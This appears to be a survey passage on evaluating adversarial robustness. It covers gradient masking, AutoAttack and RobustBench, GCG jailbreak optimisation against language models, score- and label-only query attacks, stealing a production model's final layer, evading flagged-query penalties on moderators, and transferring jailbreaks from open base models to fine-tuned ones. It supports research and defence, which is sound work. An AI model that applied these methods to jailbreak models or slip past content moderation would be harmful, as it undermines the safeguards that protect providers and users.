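|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (rewrites each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as compression and rebuilding from patches) | Shattered, random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a measure for detecting altered inputs) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random units) | Random | 0% |
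| Random resizing and padding | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards more typical ones) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the picture with an image generator) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | No masking | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | No masking | 15% |

The budgets and datasets differ, so the table is not a ranking. For example, the 55% for Defense-GAN comes from handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend than photographs.

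A defence's own paper can contain the warning signs, as the thermometer encoding paper did. The designers combined the defence with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against attacks transferred from another network. The transferred attacks used less information and still did better, which should have been grounds for suspicion. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. Adding thermometer encoding had made the network weaker, probably because the developers had trained it on examples from an attack that barely worked.

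The designers of the random resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### Checks for masking

*Obfuscated Gradients* gives five warning signs that a tester can check for with little more than the attacks they already have. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) ran all five checks on its own defence, which passed.

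| Warning sign | What the 2021 defence did |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | 76.81% accuracy after 1 step, 44.83% after 40 |
| An attack without the weights beats one with them | 70.13% accuracy under transfer, 44.83% under the white-box attack |
| An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed | 0% accuracy |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack missed | No failures in 100,000 random points |
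| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% accuracy at budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255 |

The five checks are good at exposing badly broken evaluations, but an attack can pass all of them and still leave the measured accuracy several points too high. In the same 2021 paper, a stronger set of attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from 44.83% to 39.43%.

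### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a set of attacks, so that researchers could test defences without tuning an attack for each one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they traced many misleading evaluations to the fixed step size and loss of ordinary PGD.

Their version starts with a step size of twice the budget so that it can explore. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

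The trouble with the loss is easiest to see in the four-weight classifier. Multiplying all its weights by 100 leaves every label the same, but the score of x becomes 70, and a computer working at ordinary precision rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient, −(1 − p)w, is then zero, so PGD never moves. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a real CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry in the gradient was zero until they divided the model's scores by a constant. Their improved PGD reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered pictures to 79.67% with the usual loss and 41.16% with a new loss.

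The new loss divides the Carlini-Wagner objective by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the result doesn't change.

AutoAttack runs the improved PGD once with each of the two losses, a third gradient attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes, using only the target's scores and up to 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

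Square Attack is useful in a white-box test even though it ignores the weights, because masked gradients don't affect an attack that never computes them. k-Winners-Take-All is a CIFAR-10 defence whose designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of PGD reduced this to 39.99% and 32.34%, the third gradient attack did not fool the network on any picture, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Square Attack also matched or beat every gradient attack on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested on handwritten digits, including the one from Mądry and colleagues.

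In tests of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defences with AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the benchmark's standard tool. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, is 73.71%. The model that achieved it, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), correctly labels 93.68% of unaltered images. It still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). On CIFAR-100, which has 100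 classes, the best robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

An entry called MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the already trained Bartoldson model, appears to do better on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. When testers replaced that operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the addition. The whole apparent gain therefore came from gradient masking. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 has the same pattern, with MeanSparse scoring 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack.

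*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because the study uses unadjusted AutoAttack figures. The RobustBench leaderboard instead ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, partly to stop developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. For example, 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 7.40%, from 18.50% under AutoAttack.

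AutoAttack seems to be close to the best that current methods can do against the CIFAR-100 leader, which relies on adversarial training without any such additions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) presents a gradient attack that beats AutoAttack on several models and runs more than five times faster, but against this model it improved on AutoAttack's result by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000.

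Robust accuracy probably won't reach 100% at this budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how it grows with model size and data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer match their labels. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 96 of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, and the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate.

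### From pixels to words

An attacker can't nudge a token as they would a pixel, only replace it with another from the language model's fixed vocabulary. The gradient can still suggest which replacements to try. The model represents the token at position i as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list has one entry, g<sub>i,b</sub>, for every token b in the vocabulary, and replacing token a with token b should change the loss by roughly

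$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, used a gradient-based estimate to choose which letters to swap. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for attacking language models, therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. The attacker adds a string of tokens to the prompt and tries to make a chosen reply t, usually the opening of a compliant answer, as likely as possible. The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply, which the model produces one token at a time:

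$$L(x) = -\sum_{i} \log p\big(t_i \mid x,\, t_{<i}\big)$$

At each step the attacker uses the gradient to list the most promising replacements for every position, draws a random batch from the lists, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that this final choice depends on the actual loss, not the gradient's estimate of it. A low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak, since a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse.

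Optimising text this way takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues give the usual settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, to optimise 20 tokens. That is 256,000 runs of the model for one string, while a 20-step PGD attack on a picture needs 20 gradients. Even so, each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of the possible single-token replacements, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 640,000 ways to replace one token out of 20.

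Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that gradient attacks on language models were "still unreliable". Because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, they generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their own gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one of the 12 defences they studied, but a method that needs no gradients reached 98%. They also note that skilled people routinely beat algorithms at attacking language models, whereas in earlier research on images, simple algorithms broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

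Work from 2026 mostly supports that judgement. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On a Qwen model, a version that chose replacements at random did about as well as the gradient-guided version, and sometimes better. This result covers only one model and one kind of attack, but it suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from trying many candidates and keeping the best, which a tester could do with the model's scores alone.

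*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the exact gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. This speeds up shortlisting candidates, but the gradient is only a small part of the work when the attack has to run 512 candidates at every step.

GCG is still commonly used. *Chatter Attack* (November 2026), which studies attacks that increase a model's computing costs, uses it for the white-box case. But *Claudini* (2026) reports that an automated research system discovered white-box attacks that outperform earlier ones when every method gets the same amount of computation and is tested on target replies not used to develop it. A language model that withstands GCG may therefore still fail against a better attack that uses the same weights.

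## Attacks that use only the system's answers

Without the weights, a tester can still try many changes to an input and keep the best, as GCG does at the end of each step. Such searches usually take many more queries if the target returns only a label or text instead of scores, because each answer gives less information.

### Scores

A 224 by 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the method that took five queries on the four-weight classifier needs 150,529 to get a single gradient. A 20-step PGD attack would need about three million queries.

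Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their attack adds random noise u to the picture and queries the target, then subtracts the same noise and queries it again. After n such pairs, the estimated gradient of the score F is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

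where σ sets the size of the noise. Directions that change the score a lot count for more in the sum.

Suppose a tester tries only two directions on the four-weight classifier, (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The score changes by 3 per unit of movement along the first and by 1 along the second, so the estimated weights are (2, −1, 1, 1). The true weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), so three of the four signs are right. At ε = 0.2, an attack based on this estimate lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.1, just short of flipping the label. Using four queries instead of five hardly justifies the loss of accuracy. For an input of 150,528 numbers, the reduction in queries is far larger, and PGD tolerates rough estimates because it takes many small steps.

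Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 through three versions of the same interface, limiting changes to the picture to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had to produce a specific wrong label, which they chose at random for each picture. The last column gives the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for a commercial image service.

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
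|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the target returns only its top label, the attack starts from a picture that already has the label the attacker wants and gradually blends in the original. It can't start from the original because the wanted label wouldn't appear in the answer. If there is no score either, the attack makes one by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the label stays the same. The version that needs only a few scores also fooled Google's commercial image service, which returned up to ten labels with scores that did not add up to one.

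Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradient estimates. Square Attack, which AutoAttack later adopted, works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe up or down by the full budget in each colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position and shift all its pixels by the full budget, choosing up or down at random for each colour.
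3. Query the target. Keep the change if it narrowed the gap between the correct label's score and its closest rival's, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. Squares work well because many image networks begin by scanning small square patches, and a block of changed pixels fills more of these patches than the same number of scattered pixels. In one comparison, scattering the changes raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

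Square Attack, with up to 10,000 queries per picture and the same budget of 0.05, failed on at most 0.3% of pictures for each of three ImageNet networks. It averaged between 31 and 197 queries. On one network the median was 1, so the opening stripes were usually enough. These counts are much lower than those in the table, but the task was much easier because any wrong label counted as a success.

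Square Attack can also beat attacks that use the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the handwritten-digit network from Mądry and colleagues, limiting changes to each image to a straight-line distance of 2.5, a type of limit the network's training had not covered. PGD with 100 random starts left 36.0% robust accuracy, and Square Attack left 2.4%. On another digit network with masked gradients, PGD left 62.4% after one run and 4.1% after 10,000 restarts, while Square Attack left 6.1% after one run.

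### Labels only

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first label-only attack that worked on large image networks. The method, called the Boundary Attack, starts from a picture that the target already gets wrong, which can be random noise, and moves it towards the original image. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. It rejects any move that brings back the correct label. When about half of the sideways moves succeed, the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is about right. If far fewer succeed, the attack takes smaller steps.

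Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the attack used 1.2 million queries per picture. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a faster gradient attack, needed about 44 passes in total. The attack's mean squared change to the picture was about half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack and a third larger than DeepFool's. Lacking inside access therefore mostly increased the number of queries rather than the size of the change. Many of those queries also go into shrinking a change that is already small. In one example, after about 10,000 queries people saw only a cat in a picture that the network still labelled a Dalmatian.

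Like Square Attack, the Boundary Attack is unaffected by gradient masking. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. The Boundary Attack still fooled the defended networks, with image changes only slightly larger than those needed for undefended networks on handwritten digits and a little over twice as large on CIFAR-10.

Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured several of them on ResNet-50, counting any wrong label as a success. One of them, RayS, needed 328 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255. Producing a particular wrong label remains difficult. *SoK*, by Suya and colleagues, reports that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks that see every score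 almost always succeed within the same number of queries.

### Comparing query counts

Query counts are comparable only if the attackers had the same resources, and published comparisons often ignore this. Suya and colleagues re-examined an attack that used four surrogate models to save queries. The paper that introduced it reported a 97.7% success rate with an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 100% and an average of 2,317 queries for Square Attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried adversarial examples built with those models, then ran Square Attack only on the images where the examples failed. The success rate stayed at 100% and the average fell to 117 queries.

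Comparing attacks at equal numbers of steps can also mislead. Researchers usually do this for attacks that run on the tester's own computer, often allowing 10 steps, or 40 when the attack needs a particular wrong label. When Suya and colleagues let attacks run longer, one rose from under 20% success to nearly 80%. With equal steps, that attack did slightly worse than one of its rivals, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes. Only the comparison by time would matter to an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time.

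Suya and colleagues also criticize evaluating attacks in easy settings. When any wrong label counts as a success and the target has no defences, many attacks succeed almost every time, so the results are little help in predicting which would work best against a robust model.

### Text only

A chat service usually returns only text. The attacker, either a person or another language model, sends a request, reads the reply, revises the request and tries again. A reply carries more information than a label, since a model may refuse outright, answer part of the question or explain its objection. If a second model scores how close each reply came to the attacker's goal, the search has the same structure as Square Attack, with rewritten sentences in place of squares.

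An attacker who gets the same refusal every time can try to build a score by sending the same prompt repeatedly, much as Ilyas and colleagues did with noisy pictures. Most services pick each word partly at random, so 100 replies to one prompt give a rough estimate of how often the model refuses it. If a rewording lowers the true refusal rate from 95% to 90%, the difference between two samples of 100 replies averages only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the attacker will often miss such an improvement or see one that isn't there.

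These searches can nevertheless do as well as attacks that use the weights, as Nasr and colleagues found against one defence.

### What an interface gives away

If the service also returns each word's probability, one query per prompt can replace those 100 queries. The target then becomes grey-box, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Fine-tuning services can also reveal how likely a model is to give a certain reply, even if its chat interface returns no probabilities. A customer uploads example prompts and replies, and the service trains a private copy of the model on them. Some services report the loss during training, which is normally based on the negative log-probability of the customer's reply, the quantity that GCG is designed to lower. The first reported loss describes the model before training has changed it much.

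Attackers can recover some of a model's weights through its interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer is a matrix that converts perhaps 2,000 internal numbers into a score for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

The method relies on a model having fewer internal numbers than tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose a model has two internal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two columns of the matrix, so any third list is a combination of two earlier ones, unless those two are multiples of each other. By collecting lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, an outsider learns how many internal numbers there are, which is the model's width. The lists also reveal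 the matrix, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

The services gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time into the top five and pieced together all the scores. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering the full matrix for one of these models would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces.

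Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack. An attacker who can adjust token scores but sees only the chosen token can still recover the full list of scores, with about 15 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer and no immediate practical consequences. One layer isn't enough to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a prompt, so recovering it would be little help to an attacker who wanted to use GCG.

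### The cost of being seen

Query counts treat every query as equally expensive. This is reasonable if the attacker pays a fixed price for each, or holds an encrypted copy of the model and can query it without limit. It is a poor description of a spam filter or a content moderator, which may punish the sender when it catches something. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore split the cost in two:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

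Here c₀ is the cost of any query, and c<sub>flagged</sub> is the extra cost of a query that the target labels as bad. One guess, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in an album but restricted them for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

Label-only attacks follow the boundary where the system's label changes, so they repeatedly send queries that fall on the flagged side. In tests on ResNet-50 that treated the original label as the bad one, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. RayS needed the fewest queries, but 244 of its 328 were flagged. Attacks that use scores probably have a larger share of their queries flagged, since they start from the bad image itself and can stop at the first version that gets through.

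Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, allowing changes large enough to be noticeable. The RayS attack typically needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The detector was a paid service meant to receive such images, and it didn't penalize users for submitting them. On a platform that restricted each account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 25 accounts for one picture. Stealthier versions of the attacks reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but some made hundreds of times as many queries overall.

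Refused requests could also count against attackers on chat services, where the provider can log each one and link it to an account. If a developer switches off bans for its testers, their query budget doesn't reflect this risk.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly guess. They choose the easiest method that works, and older methods still work. They also face a whole system in which the model is only one component, and some systems give them no direct answer to learn from. Facebook's spam defence had four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers blocked attacks that relied on many attempts, and few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. Any result an attacker could see might come late and reflect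 several layers at once.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which in July 2022 could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a few of the others and found evasion techniques that were decades old.

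This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a page that completely fooled the detector would not have been among the pages it was uncertain about. An adversarial example also doesn't necessarily show how its maker found it. The group accepts that it can't prove the claim in its paper's title.

The third case Apruzzese and colleagues describe is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that query counts alone understate the effort behind an attack, because a team can use fewer queries by taking more time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's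 time.

Later work repeats the argument but adds little evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders normally can't query, and argues that the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that need no knowledge of the model. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it does not independently confirm their finding. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who runs a search like GCG's but picks candidates at random instead of using gradients. In its tests of the gradient version, adding candidates at each step soon stopped helping much, because the gradient already identified the positions that mattered.

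Apruzzese and colleagues also infer that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since they are the most common kind. This is in tension with Kerckhoffs's principle, but less so when the defence is one of several layers, as at Facebook.

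## Attacks through a copy or a shared component

Square Attack and RayS run a new search for every picture, so attacking a thousand pictures takes a thousand searches. An attacker can instead use queries to train a copy of the target. The copy needs to be trained only once, and the attacker can then use its gradients to build attacks in private, sending the target only the finished results. If the target's developer started from a public model, the attacker may be able to use that model instead of training a copy. Both routes depend on transferability, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another.

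### Training a copy from the target's answers

Earlier researchers had trained surrogates on labelled data that they collected themselves, which is expensive when the target learned from tens of thousands of examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target to label the data instead. Their attacker gets only the top label for each input and knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. The attack has five steps:

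1. Collect a small set of inputs like those the target handles, such as ten images of each digit for a digit classifier. They need not resemble the target's training data closely.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate that suits the task.
3. Send every input to the target and record the label.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one by moving every pixel a fixed distance, in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output for the recorded label. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

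The fifth step puts new inputs where the surrogate's answer is changing fastest, because more labels help most there. Adding random noise to the inputs instead produced labels that surrogates failed to learn from, probably because noise is so unlike the inputs the target normally handles. The surrogate's architecture made relatively little difference. The surrogate has to put the boundaries between labels roughly where the target does, but it doesn't otherwise need to be an accurate copy.

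The attacker's set of query inputs doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds and 51,200 after nine. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) slows this growth by doubling the set for only a few rounds and then adding a fixed number of inputs per round. With three doublings and 400 new inputs in each of the next six rounds, the attacker needs 3,200 queries instead of 51,200.

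Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on classifiers that three commercial services had trained for them. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered inputs, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The surrogates for Amazon and Google were logistic regressions, about as simple as the four-weight classifier. The attack also got past defences that had made gradient attacks harder, because those defences protect only the target and leave the surrogate's gradients unaffected.

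### Why the same input fools two models

Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose the budget ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and s the gradient of the surrogate's loss. The attacker knows only s, so the best available move is a distance ε in the direction of s. To a first approximation, this raises the target's loss by

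$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and θ is the angle between g and s. An attacker with the target's weights can move along g itself, which makes cos θ equal to 1.

The first factor is the size of the target's gradient, which limits every attack, whatever the attacker knows. The second is the alignment, cos θ, which gives the fraction of the possible damage that a transfer attack achieves. For the hand-made surrogate with one wrong sign, cos θ is 0.95.

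The formula treats the loss as linear, but real losses curve, and an attack usually climbs towards a peak in the surrogate's loss. If that peak exists only because of the particular examples the surrogate was trained on, the target probably has no peak in the same place. The third factor is therefore variability, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of similar data.

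Demontis and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from surrogates to a target, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s and six kinds of model, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The attackers trained their surrogates on 5,900 images that the target had not been trained on, and they never queried the target. On average, attacks from simpler surrogates transferred better because those surrogates learned smoother functions that varied less from sample to sample. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images did about as well. Simpler models were also harder to attack because their gradients were smaller. Gradient size can be compared this way only between versions of the same kind of model, and the logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the easiest model to fool.

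Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were easy to fool when classifying images of digits. One tree distinguished an 8 from a 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the tree's answer. In a second experiment, on Android malware, the attackers could only add features to a program, up to 30. Random forests were much harder to fool there because so few changes rarely affected every tree. The other results were mostly the same as for digits.

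An attacker without the target's gradients can't measure how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, but can still choose a simple surrogate. The attacker can also change the input by the full amount allowed, because an input that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's. In attacks that corrupt a model's training data, however, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target.

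### A shared backbone

A surrogate trained from scratch may align poorly with the target. If the target's developer built on a public backbone, the attacker can start from the same weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps, and how much an attacker gains from also knowing how the developer trained the model afterwards.

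They used 21 public backbones for images. All had learned from unlabelled pictures, through tasks such as restoring missing colours or putting shuffled pieces back in order. On top of each one, the researchers trained classifiers with every combination of three choices:

- Dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet breeds or a set of flower species.
- Tuning mode: retrain all the weights, or leave the backbone alone and train only the new layers on top of it.
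- Depth: one new layer or three.

This gives 16 recipes per backbone. The study had 352 models in all, apparently including a second set of 16 for one backbone. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other models on the same backbone as surrogates. A surrogate that differed from the target only in its dataset represented an attacker who knew the whole recipe except the dataset. Sixteen models per backbone make about 5,000 pairs of surrogate and target, and the study's figure of roughly 20,000 comparisons also counts the different types of attack.

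The study compared each transferred attack with a white-box attack on the same target. Not knowing the tuning mode weakened the transferred attacks most, followed by not knowing the dataset and then the depth. If the developer had trained only the new layers, transferred attacks did almost as well as white-box ones. If the developer had retrained all the weights, transferred attacks were much weaker, and knowing more about how the target was trained hardly helped. This makes sense because the attacker holds exact copies of nearly all the target's layers in the first case, while every layer may have changed in the second.

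Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that uses nothing except the backbone. A backbone turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), and the layers on top use only this list to choose a label. The attack runs PGD on the loss

$$L(x,x') = 1-\cos\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

which measures how far the list for the altered picture x′ points away from the list for the original. Suppose the original gives (3, 4). An altered picture that gives (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04, while one that gives (−4, 3) points at a right angle to the original and has a loss of 1. The search has to start from a slightly randomised picture because the loss is at its minimum at the original, where its gradient is zero. The attacker needs no labels, no training data and no queries.

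This attack did better than almost all the surrogates and came close to white-box attacks. On average, it also changed the target's output probabilities more than white-box attacks did.

Arakelyan and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains more from a backbone's weights or from knowing how the target was trained. They trained two sets of models on one backbone, a ResNet-50, using the same recipes but different batch sizes (the number of pictures in each training step). One set supplied the targets, and the other represented an attacker who knows the whole recipe but lacks the final weights. On average, the attack that used only the backbone did at least as well as the informed attacker. The researchers conclude that having a backbone's weights is equivalent to knowing everything else about the target. However, the informed attacker's models also started from that backbone, so the experiment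 supports only a narrower claim, that for this one backbone the recipe added little to what an attacker could already do with the public weights.

The study's comparison with black-box attacks is weak. Its baseline was Square Attack with only 10 queries per picture, far fewer than that attack usually needs, so the result is little evidence of what an attacker without the backbone could do with more queries.

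The average transfer rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 48% to 90% depending on the backbone, and on the flowers from 25% to 50%. These rates include every altered picture that the target misclassified, even those it would have misclassified without the alteration, so a high rate may partly reflect a poor classifier.

Developers can save compute by training only a model's top layers, but if the backbone is public, an attacker already has most of the model. Keeping the other training details secret then offers little protection.

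### Language models built on open ones

Companies often build a specialised language model by fine-tuning an open one, which means training it further on their own data. They keep the new weights private, but anyone can download the original, called the base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks built on the base model also work on the private models fine-tuned from it.

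The researchers started with four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on two datasets of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when nobody attacked them. The researchers then ran attacks using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and a language model judged the replies.

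The table gives the average success rate over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. PGP, the group's own attack, uses the base model's internal activity to guide its search, while PAIR uses only the target's replies.

| Attack | Attacker's main resource | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b | DeepSeek-7b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Fine-tuned model's weights | 47.4% | 38.8% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
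| GCG | Base model's weights | 24.4% | 12.4% | 22.8% | 12.6% |
| PGP | Base model's weights | 60.4% | 51.2% | 86.8% | 65.4% |
| PAIR | Queries only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 34.4% |

The two GCG rows are the fairest test of how much the private weights help, because the algorithm is the same in both. Attackers with only the base model succeeded between a third and a half as often as those with the private weights. PGP did better than white-box GCG on all four models, but it is a stronger algorithm. It also lost effectiveness in the transfer, since it succeeded on between 82% and 100% of requests against the base models. Methods that don't use the base model did poorly on the two Llama models, which supports Tan and colleagues' argument that attackers need it. But PAIR, one of those methods, beat white-box GCG on DeepSeek and nearly matched it on Gemma.

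The researchers attacked the five descendants of Llama-2-7b with PGP prompts they had built on six different models. Prompts built on Llama-2-7b itself worked 54% to 69% of the time. Prompts built on the other five models, including Llama-2-13b, a larger model from the same family, worked 0% to 4% of the time. An attacker therefore has to know which base model the target came from, or try several.

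Most of the jailbreaks that worked on a base model still worked after fine-tuning. In a separate test with 250 requests, GCG found working prompts for 88 on Llama-2-7b, and between 68 and 78 of those prompts also worked on each of the model's five descendants. GCG's low success rate on the descendants therefore seems to come mainly from its low rate on the base model.

Tan and colleagues explain the transfer through the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each prompt at each layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the base model's hidden states whether a jailbreak would transfer. It was right 84% to 92% of the time for Llama-2-7b and 68% to 72% for Llama-3-8b. They infer that the base model already encodes the features that make a prompt transfer, and that fine-tuning leaves them largely in place. PGP searches for prompts whose hidden states lie further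 in the direction the classifier associates with transfer.

One result complicates this explanation. Two non-linear classifiers predicted successful jailbreaks about as accurately as the linear one (90.5% and 92.7%, against 91.4%), but PGP attacks guided by them succeeded only 2% and 3% of the time, compared with 59% for those guided by the linear one. Evidently, a classifier can predict success from patterns that don't help an attack succeed.

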